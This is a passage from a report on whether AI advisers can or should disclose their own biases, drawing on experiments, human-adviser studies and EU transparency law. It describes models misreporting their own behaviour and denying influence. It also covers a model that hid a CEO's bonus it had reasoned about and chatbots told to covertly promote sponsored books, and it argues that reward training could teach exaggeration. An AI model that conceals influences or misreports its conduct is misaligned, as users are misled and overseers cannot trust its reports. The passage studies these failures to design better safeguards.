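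More capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for the newest models' self-descriptions was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models', and the data are compatible with anything from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed, mainly on demographic bias and giving way to users. This is a faint sign of real self-knowledge. None of the nine tests measured opinions on contested moral or political questions, so models might describe their political views more accurately than the habits that were tested.

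Two studies give little reason to expect an AI to report its own bias accurately. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the preferences language models stated with those their choices revealed, and found that the two diverged substantially. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested, within each model, whether stronger agreement with a statement about its character predicted stronger signs of that trait in matching scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was reversed, with stronger agreement generally predicting weaker signs of the trait.

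### Ignorance or reticence

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' errors about their own behaviour leaned one way, whereas ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions. On the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. On the test for misuse of dangerous tools, they underestimated their own rate by 42 points.

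Some of this looks like reticence. When the researchers asked about any named model in the misuse test, the models almost always gave a flat denial, but their answers about AI agents in general varied sensibly with the situation. The models evidently had some relevant information and did not use it when the answer would incriminate a particular model. But Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and a model trained on many sentences beginning "I would never" could produce a denial without concealing anything.

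The woman could use this by asking which way AI systems tend to lean on questions about charity, instead of asking whether this one is biased. The answer would probably be less flattering and at least as accurate, although it would not reveal anything specific to the system she is using.

### Explaining what swayed an answer

Explaining one answer may be easier for an AI than describing its general tendencies. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by asking models from five families to make moral choices, such as whether to save five young people or six old people. In some versions they added a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group. The cues changed the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions.

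In the life-saving questions, about 18% of the statistically significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the cue. The models' written reasoning often criticized the cue as unfair or discriminatory, which suggests that they overcorrected for it.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked models whether anything in the question had tried to influence them and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of trials where a cue had backfired, pushing the model the other way, the model correctly named the cue but denied that it had made any difference. This figure mostly reflects OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's model had far fewer backfires, and it correctly reported the cue's effect in 92% of those on the life-saving questions. So models can sometimes report such an influence, and developers may differ in how well they train models to do it.

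The 78% also doesn't mean that 78% of the denials were false. If a cue moves the share of answers favouring one group from 50% to 65%, it may have changed as few as 15 answers in every 100, and the model could truthfully deny any effect on the other 85. The result does show that a model can deny being influenced on each choice even when its choices as a whole have clearly shifted. An advisee sees only one answer, so she can't detect the shift.

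Many models now work through a problem in text before they answer, and reading that reasoning is a possible alternative to asking about bias afterwards. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, give an example of how far the reasoning and the answer can differ. They asked models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut a research programme. Cutting it would have lifted the company's profit just over the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. In one trial the model calculated this in its reasoning and added that the bonus should not be the main consideration. It then recommended the cut to the chief executive because a lead chemist had left and margins were tight, without mentioning the bonus.

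So and Imas point out that a short recommendation always omits things, so this example alone doesn't prove concealment. It also doesn't prove that the bonus caused the recommendation. In other trials, the models openly gave the bonus as a business reason for the cut. A reader of those recommendations would learn about the bonus but see no sign that the adviser considered it a conflict of interest.

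A model can also mention a conflict in a way that reassures the reader. *Value Leakage* (2026), which argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers, includes a test in which a user asks for research to help choose between two employers, one of which made the model. The researchers distinguish between admitting that the conflict affected the answer, merely mentioning it, and denying it. They count a model that raises the conflict and then declares it resolved as denying it. This rule is sensible because a reader who accepts "I was made by one of these companies, but I have set that aside" is trusting the kind of self-assessment that models do badly.

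### When there is no settled view to report

A disclosure such as "I tend to put preventing harm above loyalty" assumes that the model has a stable ranking of values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models by asking which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical injury or an act of disloyalty. They then repeated every question with the order of the wrongs reversed, which should make no difference. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, the reversal changed how the model ranked the moral principles, or where its choices failed to form a ranking.

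Averaging the answers gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A model that disclosed this ranking would describe its average accurately but many of its answers wrongly. The woman who asked about charity would receive one answer, and its slant could depend on which option she mentioned first.

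The problem may be smaller in practice. Wasson and colleagues measured the choices models made before any written reasoning, and reasoning sometimes changes a model's conclusion. People's moral judgements also depend on the order of the options. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that larger models, and models with more training in following human wishes, were generally more likely to stick to a choice once they were told which values it served. That is a milder test than predicting behaviour, but it suggests that the gap between a model's words and its choices can shrink.

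### Training a model to know itself

A developer can measure a model's behaviour, so it could train the model to report the measurements. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had been trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before. For example, a model trained to report that it gives way to 30% of objections might give way to only 20% after that training. The developer could measure and train again, but nobody has shown that the reported and actual rates would eventually match.

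Training the models on overall rates improved their predictions of overall rates but not their predictions from the exact questions. The learning also didn't transfer broadly from one kind of behaviour to another, so a model that had learned to report its demographic bias would probably not have learned anything about its leanings on charity.

Training models to admit faults in general carries a different risk, though this is an argument and not a finding. If a developer rewards every admission of bias, a model can earn the reward most easily by admitting bias in every answer. Its users would then get the equivalent of the general notice that AI can be biased, which made almost no difference to people's economic beliefs. To avoid this, the developer would have to reward only correct admissions, which again requires someone to measure the bias first.

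Developers could give the model a record of its measured bias instead of retraining it. Another model could read that record equally well, so the disclosure would then depend on the measurements rather than the model's self-assessment.

### Instructions to favour something and say nothing

Unlike a slant picked up in training, a hidden instruction is written down, usually in the text a company puts before the user's first message. The model could therefore repeat the instruction, but whether it does depends on the rules it follows.

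In their online bookshop, Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books without letting shoppers notice. Of the people who used it, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. They scored an average of 9.5% at identifying the promoted books, compared with 17.9% for people who used the persuasive chatbot that had no instructions to hide its aim.

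Concealment made the chatbots less persuasive, however. The chatbot that was not told to hide its aim led 61.2% of people to a sponsored book, and hiding the aim removed about half of that influence above chance. Labels had removed only about 14%, if they had any effect. To avoid notice, the chatbots toned down their sales pitch. They wrote about 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one, down from 67, and made less effort to connect the book to the shopper's tastes. A company that cared only about sales would have done better with an honest label than by hiding its aim. The same may not apply to a political campaign, which has more to lose if people discover what it is doing.

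People have some defence against a chatbot's bias that doesn't rely on its candour. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. It found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. A table sets the options side by side, which makes it harder for a chatbot to praise one and neglect the rest. No such table exists for most moral questions, and the chatbot would still choose which options to list.

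AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, may fail to disclose a conflict even when nobody has told them to hide it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined what agents did when a user's recorded preference clashed with a set procedure. In 1,383 runs, they mentioned the conflict 5.1% of the time, stopped to ask 5.9% of the time, and otherwise disclosed nothing. When an agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text 98.8% of the time, so an agent that only acts would need its designers to give it a way to disclose.

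### Does disclosure make a model's advice worse?

Human advisers with an unavoidable conflict of interest often exaggerated more after disclosing it, either to offset how much they expected people to discount their advice or because the warning made them feel freer to mislead. There seems to be no direct test of either effect in AI models, though one part of So and Imas's study comes closest.

In their main experiment, eight models gave advice on spending across 5,757 trials. The researchers varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models reporting to the chief executive cut the investment's budget by 8.1 percentage points more when his bonus was at stake than when it was already safe. For models reporting to the auditor, the extra cut was 4.3 points. That difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up gave clearer evidence of favouritism.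 The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's boss and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

So and Imas then told some models to identify and state any conflicts of interest before recommending anything. In the four models they could compare, this reduced the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to about 7.3, though the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point reduction to a 3-point increase. A more specific instruction, which named the bonus as a conflict and told the model to ignore it, cut the effect to 1.9 points.

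This is a weak test of the effect seen in the human advisers, because the model addressed its recommendation to the chief executive, who knew about his own bonus and benefited from the slant. He had no reason to discount the advice, so the model had no discounting to offset, and it could not excuse the slant by having warned the person it harmed. The researchers also ran the trials with and without the instruction partly in different months.

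The bookshop is closer in that respect because the shoppers had a reason to be wary, but the labels hardly changed the chatbots' tactics. The chatbots could probably have adapted to the labels, since they sometimes mentioned the sponsorship to shoppers.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how models exaggerate when they do not disclose their bias. In their version of the game described at the start, each model knew the true number and was told how far above it the advisee's choice should ideally be for the model. The models nearly always reported the true number plus that amount. With a true value of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was 0.52. Emphasising honesty or the model's own payoff made very little difference. An advisee who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth, and the models did not add more to offset this. But each model sent a single message and got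 no reply, so it never faced an advisee who had started to discount.

Some evidence suggests that a model's past conduct can affect its choices. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model's moral history changes what it does next, based on research about people who behave selfishly after a good deed. According to its title, that history can shape and steer a model's choices. An honest disclosure might act as the good deed, but testing that would take a different experiment.

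A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could give a model an incentive to favour high answers, then ask it questions with known answers, such as house prices, and moral questions it had already answered without the incentive. In one group the model would disclose its incentive to the advisee, in another the website would disclose it and inform the model, and in a third the model would write an unrelated sentence of the same length. A control group would have no disclosure. The researchers would measure how far the advice moved from the true price or from the model's original answer.

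To tell the two human mechanisms apart, the researchers would also vary what the model was told about the advisee. If the model exaggerated more when told that advisees subtract 20% than when told that they subtract nothing, it would be compensating for the discount. If it exaggerated more after disclosing even when told that advisees ignore disclosures, it would be showing something like licensing. Each group in So and Imas's study had about 220 to 320 answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that to under 2 points would take roughly nine times as many answers, or 2,000 to 3,000 per group, which is a modest number to collect from a model.

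### How training could teach exaggeration

If a developer rewarded a model for the effect of its advice, the model could learn to exaggerate after a disclosure, without feeling licensed to do so or intending to offset the discount people apply to its advice. This is reasoning that no experiment described here has confirmed.

Suppose a sales model replaces the dealer in the example of the $100 clock. Its developer rewards it more the closer the buyer's final valuation is to $110. Buyers who see no warning take $4 off the quoted price, and buyers who see one take off $9. If the model can tell the two groups apart, training will teach it to quote $114 to unwarned buyers and $119 to warned ones. Both groups then value the clock at $110, so the warning protects nobody. The model can learn this without any concept of a discount, because higher quotes earn more reward when a warning is present.

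If the model can't see the warning, training will settle on one price for everyone. With half the buyers warned, and a reward that falls with the square of the distance from $110, the best quote is $116.50. Warned buyers then end up at $107.50 and unwarned buyers at $112.50. The unwarned buyers are $2.50 worse off than if nobody had been warned, when the model would have quoted $114. A notice could therefore harm people who never read it, by changing what the model tells everyone.

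The argument depends on what the model is rewarded for. A model rewarded for sales would learn to restrain itself, as some human advisers did, if warned customers walked away from inflated prices. A model trained only to be accurate would have no reason to respond to the warning. The argument suggests testing models before and after training on persuasion. A model that has never been rewarded for changing people's minds might pass the test above, then fail it after that training.

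## Which forms of disclosure protect best?

An AI may lack information about its own slant, and a company can instruct it to hide one, so people are probably safer when somebody else discloses it. Experiments on human advisers also support this, because a disclosure puts less pressure on advisees when it comes from someone other than the adviser. Those advisees did best when they could also consult someone with nothing to gain. The best-tested protection against an AI's influence is a notice outside the chat that states what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve, which is much more than EU law requires.

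### Who makes the disclosure

In the dice experiments, advisees were more likely to choose the worse lottery when the adviser, a stranger, told them he would profit from it. Sah and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what would weaken this effect. In one, with 72 pairs, half the advisees heard about the conflict of interest from the adviser, as before. The others read about it in a note on the back of their instructions, which asked them not to mention it to the adviser.

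When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 84% of advisees took it if the adviser made the disclosure himself, and 52% did if they read the disclosure in a note. Both groups trusted the advice about equally, so the note seems to have protected people by easing the pressure on them rather than by making them more suspicious.

The next experiment, with 126 pairs, also varied whether the adviser knew that his advisee had read the note.

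| How the advisee learned of the conflict | Took the worse lottery when advised to |
|---|---|
| From the adviser | 92% |
| From a note, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| From a note, and the adviser did not know | 47% |

Each group had only about 25 to 35 advisees, but both differences were significant. If an adviser doesn't know that his advisee was warned, her refusal seems only to show that she prefers the other lottery. *Insinuation Anxiety* reports that advisees also worry less about implying corruption when an outsider makes the disclosure. The worry persists when the law requires the adviser to disclose, so a doctor can't spare her patient the awkwardness by explaining that the law requires it.

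Every advisee in these two experiments knew about the conflict, so neither experiment can show that an outside notice is better than none. In the original dice experiment, 53% of advisees who knew nothing about the conflict followed the bad advice, almost the same as the 52% of those who read the note. Disclosure by an outsider may do no more than avoid the damage that disclosure by the adviser causes.

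Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their chatbot's influence with a notice on the survey page, and the chatbot had no information about who had read it. This is the most protective arrangement in the table. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings about flattery also appeared outside the conversation and did little, so a notice from outside the chatbot can't be enough by itself. Neither team compared its notice with the same words from the chatbot.

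The main argument for an outside notice about AI is accuracy, since social pressure seems weak with chatbots. People who have read a chatbot's instructions can describe them even if the model wouldn't. A model without access to the notice also can't soften it, as some of the bookshop chatbots did when they presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

### Privacy and time to think

In Sah and colleagues' third experiment on remedies, with 139 adviser-advisee pairs, some advisees chose after the adviser had left. Others chose in front of the adviser and could change their minds once he had gone. Everyone knew the procedure in advance. The table covers advisees whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

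| | Took the worse lottery, conflict hidden | Took the worse lottery, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |
| Chose in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, after a chance to change their minds | 28% | 50% |

Both remedies helped people who had heard a disclosure. After disclosure, 43% of those who gave in while the adviser was watching changed their minds in private, but nobody did when the conflict was hidden. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that patients should have time at home before deciding on matters such as joining a clinical trial. Sah and colleagues add that people need an impersonal way to decline.

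But in every row, advisees who didn't know about the conflict resisted the advice better, although the gap in the last row could be due to chance. The privacy was also incomplete, because the adviser would learn his advisee's choice from whether a $5 voucher arrived by email.

People who consult a chatbot already decide alone, so there is less pressure for these remedies to remove. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, few shoppers changed their choice when given a chance to reconsider, though they could only exchange their book for a dollar, not another book.

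A delay could still give people time away from the advice. A charity's website, for example, might wait a day before taking a donation. The delay alone would probably remove little of an AI's influence, because in Lyu and colleagues' experiment most of the models' effect on moral judgements remained after two weeks. Its value would depend on whether the donor used the day to talk to a friend or read the other side. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether delaying a real decision improves it.

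Another design would have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The woman who asked about charity might write down 4%, then read the AI's suggestion of 10%. Her own figure might compete with the AI's as an anchor, and it would show her how far her answer had moved. That matters because most people who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem thought it had not affected them.

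In many experiments on AI persuasion, people already record their opinion before the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had everyone do this, and the people who saw no notice still moved considerably towards the AI's position. So recording an answer does not prevent steering, but since everyone did it, the experiment can't show whether people would otherwise have moved further. Recording an answer could also do harm if people defend a figure because they have written it down. If the AI's judgement is as reliable as the woman's, she should end up at 7%, and sticking to 4% would be a mistake.

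### A second opinion

In the fourth study of Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper, people who heard from a single adviser with a conflict of interest took the advice almost at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict. People gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that comparing the two led people to discount the biased advice only under nearly perfect conditions. Advisees had to know that one adviser was biased and the other was not, the biased advice had to be clearly biased, and they had to receive both pieces of advice at the same time.

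Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, also found that compulsory disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were available. Having an unbiased adviser made more difference than anything else he studied. But laypeople were bad at judging when they needed one, so he suggests making second opinions compulsory or subsidising them.

A second opinion can also affect the original adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested this with a grid of 900 dots like the one in their earlier experiments. The original adviser knew that 301 of the dots were filled and earned money if the advisee guessed too high. An independent adviser, who could study the grid but did not know the number, earned money only if she guessed correctly. Advisees always knew how both advisers were paid.

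Original advisers overstated the number of dots by 173 on average when they knew there was an independent adviser, and by 105 when they did not know or there was none. Those who knew were also more willing to admit that they were acting in their own interest. In another experiment, the option of a second opinion was enough to have a similar effect. Original advisers overstated by 173 dots when advisees could buy an independent opinion for $2, and by 112 when they could not. This resembles moral licensing, in that advisers feel less responsible for someone who can get help elsewhere.

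Advisees with two advisers still did better. In the first experiment, 48% of them came within ten dots of the answer, compared with 29% of those with one adviser. Sah and Loewenstein then varied the quality and cost of the second opinion. The independent adviser either knew the exact number of dots or had seen the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second opinion on offer | Original adviser's average overstatement, in dots | Advisees who bought it | Advisees within ten dots |
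|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 50 cents | 70 | 79% | 80% |
| Exact, $3 | 115 | 48% | 46% |
| Poor, 50 cents | 142 | 53% | 16% |
| Poor, $3 | 157 | 18% | 9% |

Original advisers exaggerated least when advisees could cheaply buy an exact second opinion that was likely to expose them. If they had been trying to offset the weight advisees would give the second opinion, they should have exaggerated most in that case. Advisees who bought this opinion gave almost no weight to the original figure, which shows that people can disregard a biased number if they have a much better one.

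The prospect of repeat business had a similar effect. Advisers who knew about an independent colleague overstated by an average of 70 dots when they expected a single round and 31 when the advisee might return.

Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the worst situation may be when a second opinion is available but nobody uses it. Their data support this only weakly. When the opinion cost $2, 20% of the advisees who declined it came within ten dots, compared with 22% of those who had no such option. The two groups may not be comparable, because those who declined tended to trust their original adviser more.

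For AI, the equivalent is to consult a second model with a different declared view, which is very cheap and offends nobody. The user also needn't tell the first model, so its advice won't change in response. None of the AI experiments described in earlier sections gave people a second model.

Two models may be less independent than two people. Blandfort and Pawar found that one model's behaviour predicts another's fairly well, so a slant in one may well be present in the other. Also, no model has the correct figure for the share of income to give away, whereas the exact adviser had the correct number of dots.

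Hearing from two advisers with opposite biases can still help. If a dealer who profits from a high price for a clock quotes $110, and one who profits from a low price quotes $92, a buyer who assumes that each errs only in his own favour can conclude that the true value lies between the two. This is less useful for deciding how much to give to charity. If one model favours giving half one's income and another favours giving nothing, nearly every position anyone holds lies between them, and a user who settled on the midpoint would be letting whoever chose the models decide her answer. Declared views help her more if she compares the reasons behind them than if she averages the figures.

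Comparing models' recommendations could also encourage exaggeration if developers rewarded models based on the user's final answer. Suppose she averages two models' figures. One model recommends 4%, and the other model's developer wants her to settle on 10%. The other model would then earn the most reward by recommending 16%. If the first model's developer wanted a low figure just as much, training would push that model's recommendation down in response. This is only a theoretical argument, but it is a reason to prefer a second model whose developer gains nothing from her decision.

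### What EU law requires

In the experiments on AI, the evidence supports notices that reveal the direction or purpose of a slant, but the law mainly requires a plain AI label, which made no measurable difference.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four duties:

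- Providers of systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, must design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people affected.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text informing the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI produced them. The rule exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

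People must receive this information clearly, no later than their first contact with the system. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The Commission's aims include reducing deception and "manipulation at scale", and it expects people who know they are dealing with an AI to make better-informed decisions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result gives little support to that expectation for chatbots. People usually recognise a chatbot without a label, so disclosure will often either repeat what they know or not be required, since the duty has an exception for obvious uses of AI. The duty should matter more where people could mistake a machine for a person, such as on the telephone.

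Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a chatbot's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, to make sure users know it is a chatbot. The instructions to persuade may come from a different organisation that uses the chatbot, called the deployer. Other parts of the Act ban some AI practices outright, but Article 50 does not require either party to tell users what the chatbot is trying to make them believe.

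The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) comes closer to doing so. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its definition of political advertising, reproduced in the European Partnership for Democracy's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), covers messages from political actors and also messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or the making of laws. The definition therefore depends partly on a message's purpose, and not on the technology that produced it.

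Each political advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor and the vote or law it concerns. According to *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, a page by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, a public notice must also give the amount paid and any targeting techniques. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they think its approach could supplement the AI Act's identity label. The table compares the rules with the notice Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested.

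| What people learn | Article 50, for chatbots | Political advertising regulation | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is AI | Yes, unless obvious | No | Yes |
| Who is behind it | No | The sponsor | An unnamed campaign |
| What it is trying to achieve | No | The vote or law concerned | The position it will argue for |
| How it does so | No | Any targeting techniques | Its methods and part of its instructions |
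| What it cost | No | Yes | No |

A comparable rule for AI advice would require the fundraising company in the charity example to display something like "We run this assistant and have instructed it to suggest higher donations." The woman would then know whose interest was involved and that the suggested figure was probably biased upward. The rule would not help with a bias that a model picked up in training, because nobody would have a purpose to declare.

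### Notices that people stop reading

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. If familiarity reduced the share of people who could recall the notice from 79%, as in their experiment, to 30%, and the notice still cut the shift in opinion by 8.6 points among those who could recall it, the average reduction would be about 2.6 points. That is a fifth of the chatbot's influence, compared with half in the experiment.

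One way to keep people from learning to ignore notices is to show them rarely. An identity label appears in every chat, but an intent disclosure is necessary only when somebody has given the chatbot an aim that its users would not expect. This approach will work less well if advertising in chatbots becomes common. A website could also show the notice beside the recommendation it concerns, instead of at the start of every session, but people learn to ignore those notices too.

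### Notices that discredit good advice

Suppose a health ministry runs a chatbot that encourages vaccination and uses only accurate facts. Disclosing its intent to persuade would probably make it less persuasive, to the detriment of people who would benefit from vaccination. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this problem for governments that want to inform the public. People who had seen their notice also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, so disclosure would do some harm to a sponsor's reputation.

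A ministry that hides its aim also takes a risk, since people trust an adviser least when they discover an interest he has concealed. The ministry could also tell people more, since Sah and Feiler's participants were less inclined to replace an adviser when they learned that he had no say in how his bonus worked. Its notice might likewise state who checks the chatbot's facts. An experiment could test whether this would preserve the influence of accurate advice without also helping inaccurate advice.

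A more precise disclosure would also reduce the damage. If the honest dealer's customers had known that his past valuations were accurate on average, they would have had no reason to mark down his price. If they knew that another dealer's valuations averaged 10% too high, they could deduct the right amount. This works only if someone measures the bias and customers believe the measurement.

### Checking that declarations are true

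An intent disclosure depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot reports. A company could declare a harmless purpose, such as helping people plan their giving, while instructing its chatbot to push for larger gifts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. A false declaration would then have legal consequences, and outsiders could check whether it was true.

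Disclosure combined with fines worked in Church and Kuang's experiment, which gives some reason to think that this would work too. Human advisers can usually claim that they meant what they said, but hidden instructions to a chatbot are easier to prove because the company has written them down, and an auditor can compare them with the declaration.

The company might show the auditor less biased instructions than the ones it uses, or train the bias into the model, so the auditor would also have to test the chatbot's behaviour. For the charity chatbot, the auditor could ask in 500 different wordings what share of income to give, first with the company's instructions and then without them. If the recommendations had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between the two averages would be accurate to within about half a point. The auditor could then detect instructions that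 raised the average by one point, without having to decide how much anyone ought to give.

Audits would also make second opinions more useful. Advisees in the 2011 study had to know that the second adviser was independent, and a company's assurance about its own model is poor evidence of that. An auditor could confirm that a model has no sponsor and no instructions to favour one side.

A slant from training is harder to audit because there may be no version of the model without it. The auditor could compare the model with other models, but they may share the slant. A panel with opposed moral views could judge the answers, but choosing the panel would raise the same ethical disagreements that made the slant hard to define. Publishing the model's average recommendation, and how much it varies with the wording of the question, would avoid the need to choose a panel. The woman could then see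 that the model usually suggests about ten per cent and decide for herself whether that is high.
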